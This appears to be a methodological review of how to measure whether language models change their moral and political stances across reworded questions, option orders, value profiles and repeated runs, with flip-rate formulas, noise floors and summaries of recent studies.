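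Adding a model's rates of agreement with a proposal and with its opposite can show whether the model tends to agree or disagree with both. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. Let p₀ be the share of answers that agree with "They should do X" and p₁ the share that agree with "They should not do X". If every answer is either agree or disagree, a coherent model should have p₀ + p₁ − 1 = 0. A positive result means the model tends to agree with both proposals, and a negative result means it tends to reject both. The average was −0.54 for four small open-weight models, −0.08 for eight American commercial models and +0.16 for four Chinese ones.

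An average close to zero can hide large errors on individual questions. In one dilemma, a father could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The American commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should, but only 2% of the time that he should not. Experimenters should therefore add the two agreement rates for each question and profile.

Rejecting both proposals can be coherent, because a person may think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone ought to do it. Human coders found only one such judgment among 198 of the models' responses, so this doesn't explain the result. It could matter more when the profile describes someone who values personal freedom, since that person may consider many things permissible that they would not recommend. A person can't coherently reject both "Euthanasia is morally acceptable" and "Euthanasia is not morally acceptable", so these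 statements make a better pair.

Longer templates cause further problems. In a related paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun treat four templates as logically equivalent. One says that the father should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, and another says that he should *not* save her if it means robbing the store. They count disagreement with the second as support for the robbery, but a respondent might disagree only because telling a father not to save his child seems callous. In *Framing Instability*, Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the longer templates also change the emphasis on the goal and add a condition, so they do not attribute the effects to negation alone.

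A model can also pass a simple test of this kind and still be biased. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A "yes" combines an affirmative verdict, a particular word and a place in the list of options, any of which might bias the answer. Huang separated these effects by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off had a bias of −0.91, which came almost entirely from a pull toward the word "no" and toward the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had a bias of −0.08 on the ordinary yes/no test, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A pull toward the word "no" may have canceled out this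 preference in the ordinary test.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the bias also varies in direction, with some models leaning strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. Correcting every model's answers by the same amount would therefore not work. For a steered model, the experimenter should run the negated statements under both the profile and its opposite, because a model that agrees regardless of content will appear to follow the tradition profile whenever the statement favors tradition.

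### Checking that the meaning survived

Researchers usually check paraphrases by reading them themselves. In Moore and colleagues' study, two authors did this for the English questions and removed three of 657 paraphrases on controversial topics. One pair they rejected, the two questions about citizenship for undocumented immigrants, is a good test for other methods. Replacing "provide" with "offer" and "path" with "route" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Is it the government's responsibility" with "Should the government" changes it.

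An entailment check run in both directions can catch a change in meaning between two questions. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The experimenter turns each question into a statement and asks a reader, or a model trained for the task, whether each statement entails the other. For example, if offering a route to citizenship is the government's responsibility, then presumably the government should offer one. But saying that the government should offer one does not imply that doing so is its responsibility, so a check in only the first direction would wrongly accept the pair. Beginning both questions with "Should the government" fixes the mismatch.

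The pair would distort the results most when the model is given the profile of someone who favors a path to citizenship but wants the government to have few duties. A model that changes its answer between the two wordings is following that profile correctly, and counting the change as a flip would penalize it.

Independent raters may be stricter than authors. Moore and colleagues asked outside raters whether all the questions in each set of German, Chinese or Japanese paraphrases meant the same thing. They said yes for 389 of 562 sets, or 69%. That is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but beating chance is a low standard for a dataset that is supposed to contain only paraphrases. Part of the gap comes from judging whole sets. If each of five wordings had an independent 93% chance of being acceptable, about 70% of sets would pass. But a failure rate of 7% per wording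 is still far above the authors' three in 657. The paraphrases in other languages may have been worse, the raters may have been careless or the authors may have been lenient. The outside raters did not judge the English sets, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

Experimenters should ask raters, "Could a sensible person answer yes to one and no to the other?" This makes raters look for a counterexample, and the citizenship pair fails this test. If they are asked only "Do these mean the same?", they are more likely to overlook small differences. Experimenters should also finish checking the paraphrases before seeing any of the model's answers. Otherwise they may reject paraphrases because they caused flips, which would make the model look more stable than it is.

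The number of wordings to keep depends on the purpose. If a model gives its less common stance on a random 10% of acceptable wordings, the chance that a set of k wordings contains at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ. That is 18% for two wordings, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Five wordings, about the number that Moore and colleagues used, will therefore often miss an occasional disagreement on a single question. They can still give a good average over hundreds of questions, where adding questions usually helps more than adding wordings. About ten carefully checked wordings seems reasonable when individual questions matter. A hundred would detect rarer disagreements, but they take much longer to check, and a few bad paraphrases among them could account for all the disagreements found.

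Each wording should also be labelled with the method that produced it. *QSTN* (2025) presents software that gives questionnaires to language models and can change the wording automatically. The paper reports that the effect on the answers depends mainly on the type of change. A single flip rate for a mixture of lead-ins, synonyms and clefts would therefore depend on the share of each type as well as on the model.

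### When a word belongs to one side

A paraphrase can pass all these checks and still change the meaning for the person in the profile. For example, "Should the law allow assisted dying for terminally ill patients?" could be paraphrased by replacing "assisted dying" with "assisted suicide". A neutral reader may well see two names for one practice, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug and the patient takes it. For someone whose profile stresses religious tradition, "suicide" may name a sin, while "dying" suggests easing a death already under way. That person could answer yes to the "dying" version and no to the "suicide" version. Someone who puts personal freedom first would have little reason to distinguish them.

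The two wordings are then paraphrases under the freedom profile but closer to a framing change under the tradition profile. If the experimenter counts changed answers under both profiles, the model will seem less stable under the tradition profile, even if it is imitating someone with that profile well. The experimenter should therefore expect consistent answers only across wordings that people with the profile in use would answer alike.

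Published test questions contain words of this kind. In Moore and colleagues' dataset, one version of an abortion question uses the phrase "a legal choice" and another uses "legally allowed". In the United States, supporters of legal abortion use "choice" to describe their position. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun treat "should withdraw retirement savings early" and "should not keep retirement savings locked up" as equivalent. "Locked up" makes saving sound like confinement, which may matter more to someone who values freedom than to someone who values security.

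Researchers can quickly screen a disputed word by showing it to people without the question and asking which side of the debate is more likely to use it. If most people on both sides give the same answer, the word needs a closer test or a replacement. The replacement can often be a plain description of the act, such as "a doctor prescribing a drug that a dying patient can take to end their life".

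The closer test is an experiment with people who hold the values in question, who can be identified with a values questionnaire such as Schwartz's. Within each group, a random half answers one wording and the rest answer the other. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Group | Support for "assisted dying" | Support for "assisted suicide" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom first | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
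| Tradition first | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

With large enough groups, these figures would justify keeping the pair for the freedom profile and dropping it for the tradition profile. The pair would also have to stay out of any comparison of flip rates between the two profiles. The test requires many people, about 175 in each half of a group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap when support is near 50%. It can also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out within a group. Asking the same people both questions several weeks apart would catch those changes, but some people might remember their first answer or have changed their minds.

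A language model playing the profile's holder would cost much less than a human respondent, but it cannot show whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. If the model's answer changed between the two wordings, the experimenter would not know whether a real holder's answer would change too or whether the model was just sensitive to the wording. Where no human test is possible, grammatical rewrites are safer because they leave almost every word in place.

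## Collecting answers and computing a flip rate

A steered model's answer can change because of the profile, the question's wording, the order of the answer options or the random sampling of its words. To separate these influences, the experimenter uses a crossed design, asking every wording of every question under every profile, repeating each prompt several times and balancing the order of the options.

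### The crossed design

An experiment might use ten questions with six checked wordings each. The experimenter asks every wording under a tradition profile, a personal-freedom profile and no profile, which makes 180 combinations. Ten runs of each combination give 1,800 answers. "Support" is the first option in five of the ten runs, and "oppose" is first in the other five. Every run starts a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

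Both profiles should face the same wordings, because a wording often shifts different personas in the same direction. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten Mistral and Qwen models play 100 invented shoppers. Each shopper read a customer's message about wanting sneakers or boots and said whether they would be interested in the product too. The researchers reworded the message and described the answers with this model:

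logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is shopper i's usual probability of saying yes, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Wording j shifts every shopper by uⱼ, and shopper i by a further εᵢⱼ. The shared shift accounted for 9% to 48% of the variance due to wording in the nine models where it could be estimated. Giving both profiles the same wordings cancels most of this shared shift, which could otherwise look like a difference in values.

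Option order can affect answers far more than wording does, so it needs balancing. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four model families on three sets of political and value questions. On average, 89% of the answers to a question matched its most common answer when the researchers reworded the instruction, but only 33% did when they changed the order of the options. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B favored whichever option came second. It kept about 87% of its original choices when only the labels changed, but 52% of its choices between two values when the order changed. An experimenter who shuffles the options once per wording will count many order effects as wording effects. Giving every wording the same mix of orders and comparing wordings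 within each order avoids this. With a third, neutral option, three rotations put each stance in each position once.

Some studies, such as *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), collect only one answer per combination. The paper acknowledges that it did not estimate variation across runs or paraphrases. A few runs per wording are usually enough to measure the variation between runs, and extra calls are more useful for testing additional wordings. For Qwen3 32B playing 50 shoppers, Helm and Priebe's test detected a difference between sneakers and boots 90% of the time with 20 wordings and 5 runs per wording, but only 29% of the time with 5 wordings and 20 runs per wording, which takes the same number of calls.

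### Reading a stance from the output

An experimenter can collect answers by having the model choose from a list of options, by reading the probabilities it assigns to those options, or by letting it write freely and grading the text for stance. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, using 206 items from the World Values Survey and models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

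- The text method had the model write its answer ten times and counted how often it chose each option.
- The token method read the probability that the model's next token (a word or part of a word) would be an option's label, such as "A".
- The sequence method scored the whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree", in proportion to 1/perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens.

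The researchers changed the format of the prompt and the order and labels of the options, but not the wording of the questions. Answers shifted considerably under every method, though less in larger models. The sequence method looked the most stable, but part of its advantage may be arithmetic, because averaging over tokens brings the options' scores closer together. Suppose the model gives "A" 90% and "B" 10%, and each label makes the other four tokens of its option certain. The sequence method turns 90/10 into about 61/39. Distributions that are closer to even differ less from each other, even if the model's preferences are no steadier. Consistent with this, the sequence method reduced the distance between distributions for every model, but clearly reduced changes in the top answer for only some.

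A scoring method also has to detect the persona's effect on the answers. Shen and colleagues added personas from six countries and measured how much closer the answers came to those countries' survey results. The token method showed the largest improvement for most models. Answers from sampled text moved less for several models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

A small number of samples can miss a shift because the less likely answer often doesn't appear. The chance of missing it depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, answers are drawn from the model's unadjusted probabilities, and lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. On a question with two options, an option with a 10% probability at temperature 1 has an 81% chance of not appearing in five samples drawn at 0.7.

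Option probabilities avoid this problem but are easy to misread. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a leading space, which is a different token from "A" without one. Shen and colleagues found that reading one version instead of the other could change more than half of the answers. Full probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and the first token is a poor guide to the answer when a model reasons at length before giving it.

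Free text is closest to how people use an assistant, but it often expresses a different stance from the menu answer. Du and colleagues compared the two in four small models. The most common stance over ten free-text answers matched the menu answer on 10% to 30% of questionnaire items and 57% to 69% of dilemmas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Removing the instructions and the menu of verdicts changed 55% of the verdicts. The free text contained no verdict in 21% of cases, compared with 2% or less for menus. A flip rate from menus therefore can't substitute for one from free text.

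Grading also introduces errors. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to label which answer each free-text argument favored, and its labels agreed substantially with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a median kappa of about 0.7. But if there are two possible stances and a grader mislabels a random 5% of answers, two answers with the same stance will receive different labels 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so a perfectly stable model would seem to flip. The paraphrase could also affect the grader's labels, so the grader should be shown one fixed version of the question with each answer, and never the profile.

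For most experiments, the practical choice is to give the model a menu of options and sample its answers, because this works with every model. The experimenter can also record option probabilities where they are available, and collect free-text answers to a subset of questions to check whether the menu changes the conclusion.

Refusals and unreadable answers should stay in the data. If a model answers one wording and refuses another, dropping the refusal hides a change that a user would notice. The experimenter can count refusals as a separate category and report the flip rate with and without them.

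### Several rates from the same answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions under one profile. Each question has six wordings, and each wording gets one stance. On seven questions, all six wordings get the same stance. Two questions split 5 to 1, and one splits 3 to 3. Let W be the number of wordings per question and nᵢ(s) the number of wordings of question i that get stance s.

| Measure | Formula for question i | 5–1 split | 3–3 split | Average over ten questions |
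|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flip | 1 if the wordings get more than one stance, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 1 − Σₛ nᵢ(s)[nᵢ(s) − 1] / [W(W − 1)] | 5/15 | 9/15 | 12.7% |
| Flips against a base wording | Other wordings that differ from the base / (W − 1) | 1/5 | 3/5 | 10% |
| One minus the consistency ratio | 1 − maxₛ nᵢ(s) / W | 1/6 | 3/6 | 8.3% |

The same sixty answers thus give rates from 8.3% to 30%. The rate measured against a base wording also depends on which wording is the base. The table assumes the base wording gets the majority answer in both 5–1 splits. If it got the minority answer in both, the rate would rise from 10% to 26%. Averaging over every choice of base gives the pairwise rate, 12.7%.

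Any-flip rates rise as the experimenter adds wordings, and the consistency ratio, which Kamal and colleagues use, tends to fall. A model that picks one of two stances at random has an average consistency ratio of 75% with two wordings and 62% with ten, but its pairwise disagreement averages 50% in both cases, so pairwise disagreement is the best default for comparing studies. The any-flip rate is still useful for finding out how many questions have a problem at all.

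None of these measures shows how far the probabilities moved. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does, by comparing whole distributions P and P′:

JS(P, P′) = ½ Σₛ P(s) ln[P(s)/M(s)] + ½ Σₛ P′(s) ln[P′(s)/M(s)]

where M is the average of P and P′. The divergence is about 0.097 for a fall from 95% to 60% and 0.005 for a fall from 55% to 45%, even though only the smaller fall is a flip. Shen and colleagues observed this difference in practice. Most of their text-completion models, which had no training to follow instructions, changed their top answer more often than the instruction-trained versions, yet their distributions moved less. Their options were closer to a tie.

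For more than two wordings, Moore and colleagues find the centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the others, and then average each wording's divergence from it. With two stances, the worst case is a model that is certain of "support" under half the wordings and certain of "oppose" under the rest. The centroid is then 50/50, and each wording's divergence from it is 0.216. Moore and colleagues report a maximum of about 0.46, which is the square root of this number. Their maximum for three stances is about 0.56, so scores for two and three stances can be compared only after dividing each by its maximum.

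When the model answers on a rating scale, the standard deviation across wordings serves a similar purpose:

SDᵢ = √[Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (W − 1)]

Here yᵢⱼ is the rating for wording j of question i, and ȳᵢ is the question's average rating. On a seven-point scale, ratings that alternate between 3 and 5 have the same standard deviation as ratings that alternate between 5 and 7. Only the first set crosses from disagreement to agreement, so a study of flips should report both the standard deviation and the stance.

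### The noise floor

A model that says "agree" 90% of the time contradicts itself in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), with no change of wording. This is the noise floor for that question. If pⱼ(s) is the probability of stance s under wording j, the noise floor for wording j is

Nⱼ = 1 − Σₛ pⱼ(s)²

and the flip rate between single answers to wordings j and k is

Dⱼₖ = 1 − Σₛ pⱼ(s)pₖ(s)

Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves the part that comes from the wording:

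Dⱼₖ − (Nⱼ + Nₖ)/2 = ½ Σₛ [pⱼ(s) − pₖ(s)]²

With two stances, the flip rate exceeds the noise floor by the square of the shift in probability. Suppose one wording gets "agree" 90% of the time and another 60%. Answers to the two wordings disagree 42% of the time. The noise floors for the two wordings are 18% and 48%, which average 33%, so the 30-point shift adds only 9 points (0.3²) to the flip rate. A 10-point shift would add only 1 point. A flip rate close to the noise floor can therefore hide a wording effect that would matter in a simulated survey, so the experimenter should also report the shift in probability.

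The two rates must use the same unit. If an experimenter takes the majority of nine runs as the stance for each wording, the noise floor for a model that answers "agree" 90% of the time is about 0.2%. Comparing flips between these majorities with the 18% floor for single answers would conceal real wording effects. Papers also define flips differently. Du and colleagues call a question flipped if its answer changes over ten identical runs, which would happen on 65% of questions for this model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) counts single answers that differ from the majority, which would give 10%. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses the flip rate between paraphrases as the baseline for framing changes, so its baseline already includes sensitivity to wording.

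Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results show how much the unit can matter. They made small edits to Reddit posts, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, and found that the verdict differed from the usual one 7.5% of the time. They concluded that this was largely within the noise floor, since 8.3% of unedited posts failed to get the same verdict in all three runs. But three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than one new answer is to differ from the usual verdict. If each post had two plausible verdicts, their 8.3% floor would be between 2.8% and 5.5% on the measure they used for edits. By that comparison, the edits had some effect. For GPT-4.1, the published rate for edits (7.3%) was well above the floor (3.9%) even without this conversion.

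The medical study measured how often answers departed from the majority decision, both when it reworded value-laden phrases in clinical cases and when it repeated identical prompts. Departures were below 9% on average for the reworded cases and 3% for the identical prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that there is none, and 9% would be three times the rate for identical prompts. As a control, the study also reversed the values described in the case. Departures then rose sharply, so the test could detect at least a large change.

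### What repeated runs have found

Noise floors vary widely between models and tasks. Du and colleagues gave four small models no profile and asked them to complete a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and to choose which of two values should come first in each of 1,613 dilemmas. The table shows the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once in ten identical runs.

| Model | Questionnaire (six options) | Dilemmas (two options) |
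|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.6% |

The number of options explains part of the contrast. When the researchers expanded the dilemmas to six options, GLM4's rate rose from 0% to 56.7%. The questionnaire figures also overstate changes of stance, because a move from "somewhat like me" to "like me" counts as a change. A noise floor of zero doesn't show that a model is stable across wordings. Mistral had a perfect score, but it kept its usual questionnaire answer only about a fifth of the time after small changes to the prompt.

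Larger models are often, but not always, steadier. When Huang repeated the same moral questions days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. Luna's average bias over the whole set barely changed because shifts in opposite directions canceled out. An experiment can therefore closely reproduce an average even when about one answer in seven has changed.

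Lowering the temperature reduces noise but may not remove it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times at a temperature of 0.2 and got inconsistent answers on more than half of the queries. The task was to predict emojis, which allows more answers than a yes/no question, so the rate for stances could be much lower. Kamal and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that sampling could not cause a change. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but a model that is nearly tied between two stances then looks certain under each wording, and a tiny shift can flip its answer. It is better to test at the temperature at which people will use the model, and to measure how often repeated runs of the same prompt disagree at that temperature.

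*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports its effects as multiples of the noise floor, the drift between two identical baselines. In its triage scenarios, an attempt to influence the model shifted choices by 15 percentage points, 14 times the 1.1-point drift. Such multiples show that an effect is real, but they measure its size poorly. Averaging over more runs reduces the drift, so doubling the runs would increase the multiple even if the model didn't change.

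### Why intervals must be clustered by question

The 150 pairs of wordings in the worked example come from only ten questions. The only question whose answers split 3–3 accounts for 9 of the 19 disagreements, and a different set of questions might not have included one like it. The 95% interval for pairwise disagreement is about 7% to 18% if the 150 pairs are treated as independent, but it widens to between zero and about 28% if the ten questions are treated as the independent units.

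The usual way to compute such an interval is a clustered bootstrap. The experimenter draws a set of questions at random with replacement, keeping all the wordings, runs and profiles of each question together, then recalculates the rate and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates. To compare two profiles or two steering strengths, the experimenter calculates the difference between their rates in each resampled set, so that both rates come from the same questions. Kamal and colleagues instead use generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows answers to the same question to be correlated.

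A cluster can contain more than one question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests 262 prompts and their paraphrases, but the prompts describe variations on 34 physical situations, so the researchers resample the situations. In a dataset such as Moore and colleagues', which has four or five questions on each topic, resampling topics would be safest.

Helm and Priebe show that a test can fail badly when it ignores shared effects. They split 50 wordings of the sneaker message into two halves and compared them as if they were different messages. There was no real difference, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, a standard sign test did so more than half the time for most models, because it treated the shoppers as independent even though each wording had shifted many of them together. Adding shoppers made the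 problem worse. A test that treated each wording as one unit stayed close to 5%. The same problem arises when an experimenter puts the same six lead-ins before every question. Each lead-in may shift the answers to all the questions together, so the experimenter should resample lead-ins as well as questions.

A small set of questions can't support fine comparisons between models, however many answers it produces. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests ten pairs of paraphrases, and each model gives the same answer to both versions in nine or ten of them. The paper gives each rate an interval of roughly 20 points either way, so these results don't show that a model with ten matches is more stable than one with nine.

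### Variation within and between personas

A crossed design can also compare the variation under one profile with the differences between profiles. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) propose two indices for this. They had 15 models play 100 personas and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks for ratings of moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. Each persona answered each item ten times.

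Let μₚᵩ be the average rating that persona p gives to question q, and σₚᵩ the standard deviation of its ten ratings. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation within a persona:

R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σₚᵩ over all personas and questions

Moral susceptibility measures the spread between personas. For each question, τᵩ is the standard deviation of μₚᵩ across the personas, and the index is its average over questions:

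S = average of τᵩ over all questions

A selection of the results shows the range of both indices.

| Model | Robustness R | Typical variation within a persona (1/R) | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

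Robustness and susceptibility are almost unrelated (r = −0.03), so a model can respond strongly to personas and still give steady answers within each one. Robustness differs by a factor of about 33 between the highest and lowest models, and susceptibility by a factor of only 1.6. The factor of 33 exaggerates the difference in steadiness, because robustness is calculated as an inverse, which magnifies differences between small numbers. Even for DeepSeek V3, ratings varied by only about 0.3 points within a persona, less than half the spread between personas.

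The model's developer accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size made no systematic difference. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because developers also differ in their training data and model designs.

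The robustness index R reflects how much ratings vary between identical runs, not how sensitive they are to wording. The ten ratings came from identical prompts at a temperature of 0.1, so 1/R is a noise floor in rating points. This noise depends heavily on temperature, and R grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. To adapt the indices to paraphrases, an experimenter could give each persona several wordings of every question, average the ratings for each wording, and calculate the standard deviation of those averages. Noise between runs would inflate this figure slightly, so the experimenter should subtract σ²/n from the variance of the averages, where σ² is the variance between identical runs and n is the number of runs per wording. The square root of the result would be in the same units as S, so comparing the two would show whether rewording a question changes the ratings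 as much as changing the persona does.

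## Flip rates reported when no profile is given

To tell whether a value profile makes a model more or less sensitive to wording, an experimenter must know how often the model changes its stance without a profile. The published results seem to conflict. In one study from 2024, a model contradicted itself on more than a third of the questions, while in another from the same year, large models were about as consistent as people. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers counted changes.

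### The dispute in 2024

Röttger and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers put each of their ten lead-ins before every proposition and set the temperature to zero. Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 propositions depending on the lead-in, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

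The lead-in should matter less than any other part of the question, yet changing it could move either model's overall score further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart. Two researchers who each used one sensible lead-in could therefore have published quite different political positions for the same model. Still, "spinning arrow" overstates how much the answers varied. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten lead-ins, and Mistral's answers never contradicted each other on 48 of the 62 propositions.

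Moore and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with their ValueConsistency dataset, which has more than 8,000 questions, counting every paraphrase and translation. They compared models with 81 people on about 130 questions, each in five wordings, covering 28 controversial American topics. The large models' answers varied no more than the participants' did. Röttger and colleagues had described models as much more unstable than people, but they had not tested any people.

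The human baseline has weaknesses, though. Moore and colleagues recorded a model's probabilities but only a yes or no from each person. A model that moved from 55% to 45% support barely changed its score, while a switch from yes to no by a person with equally mixed feelings counted as a complete reversal. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency, and the gap between people and models narrowed when they used a measure based only on final answers. The participants were also paid online workers who took a median of two and a half minutes, so some of their changes may be due to carelessness. The results support the claim that models are about as consistent as people, but not that they are more consistent.

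### Why the two studies disagree

Model size may partly explain why flip rates differ between studies. Moore and colleagues based their conclusions mainly on GPT-4o and models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, and the study of grammatical rewrites also found fewer flips in larger models. Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 because they were the most willing to choose an option. GPT-4 gave almost no usable answers, even when the prompt warned that the user would otherwise lose their job. But size can't explain all of the difference, since GPT-3.5 contradicted itself more often than Mistral 7B and is probably the larger model.

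Röttger and colleagues found more sensitivity to paraphrasing than Moore and colleagues did, even though they reworded less. They changed only a few words before the proposition, while Moore and colleagues let GPT-4 rewrite whole questions. But some of those few words may have changed the task. Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 when the prompt asked how it "perceives" a proposition instead of asking for its "perspective".

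Forcing a model to choose probably explains some of GPT-3.5's contradictions. Without the forcing prompt, it gave a usable answer to only one of the 62 propositions, so its forced answers may be weak evidence of any settled leaning. When the researchers asked for free text, while still telling the models to take a clear stance, the number of contradictory propositions fell from 14 to 10 for Mistral and from 23 to 13 for GPT-3.5. They suspect that part of this fall came from a general tendency to disagree in free text. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of forced choice more directly by adding an option such as "I have no answer", and found no significant change in consistency. Their models were also somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice.

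The choice of measure makes a bigger difference. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory unless all ten answers were on the same side. Suppose a model gives "agree" a 52% chance under five wordings and a 48% chance under the other five. At temperature zero, it agrees five times and disagrees five times, which is the worst possible result on their measure. On Moore and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 (perfect consistency) to about 0.46, it scores about 0.01.

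This may also be why Moore and colleagues found that base (text-completion) models were generally more consistent across paraphrases than the chat models built from them, except for Llama 3. Most of the base models that Shen and colleagues tested likewise had steadier probabilities but less steady top answers.

The contradiction counts look less dramatic as shares of answers. For each contradictory proposition, between one and five of the ten answers took the less common side. So between 2% and 11% of all Mistral's answers departed from its usual stance on the proposition, as did between 4% and 19% of GPT-3.5's. Most answers matched the model's usual stance, but the problem could still be serious on particular questions.

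The same set of answers can look stable or unstable depending on how consistency is measured. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked language models 249 questions from the World Values Survey, using eight versions of the prompt. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but at least six of the eight versions produced the same answer on 68.1%.

### Controversial topics and undecided models

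Moore and colleagues found chat models much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, than on controversial ones. GPT-4 labeled the topics, and human raters only partly agreed with its labels. They rated as controversial 22 of the 28 American topics that GPT-4 had labeled controversial, and also 11 of the 20 it had labeled uncontroversial.

Public controversy is also a poor guide to which disputed topics get unsteady answers. Answers on transgender rights and women's rights were among the steadiest across paraphrases, while those on nuclear energy and censorship were among the least steady. Yet Americans argue about transgender rights at least as much as about nuclear energy. A more likely explanation is that the models strongly favor one answer on some disputed topics and barely favor any on others, although loose paraphrases of the censorship and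 nuclear energy questions may also have made those answers less steady.

Medical decisions fit this explanation. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* put 50 ethical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians. In 24 of the cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The models nevertheless tended to repeat the same recommendation over ten identical runs, and how much they varied was almost uncorrelated with how much the physicians disagreed. This concerns repeated runs rather than paraphrases, but it suggests that an experimenter who wants questions likely to produce flips should choose ones on which the model has no clear preference, rather than ones that divide the public.

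### Later tests of rewording

Kamal and colleagues also applied their prompt changes to questions that have a correct answer, such as the school science problems in ARC. The table gives average consistency ratios, where 1 means that every version of the prompt got the same answer. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but the paper does not specify the exact versions.

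| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

The paraphrases reword only the instruction, so 0.888 does not measure sensitivity to a reworded question. Value questions scored 5 points lower than objective ones. Part of that gap may come from changes in how strongly the model agrees or disagrees, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers the ratio without changing the stance, and objective questions have no such neighboring answers.

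The figures for option order need more caution. The paper describes converting substituted symbols back to the original labels, but for reordered options it mentions tracking the correct answer, which value questions do not have. If the calculation compared letters instead of the options they stood for, a model that kept choosing the same option would seem to change its answer whenever that option moved. The low score on objective questions makes this plausible, since a model that knows the answer to a science problem should usually find it wherever it appears. Other studies confirm that option order matters, but 0.328 may exaggerate its effect.

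In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models 62 items from the World Values Survey, without a persona. When they reversed the answer scale, all nine became more likely to choose whichever option now came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than twenty times as often as before.

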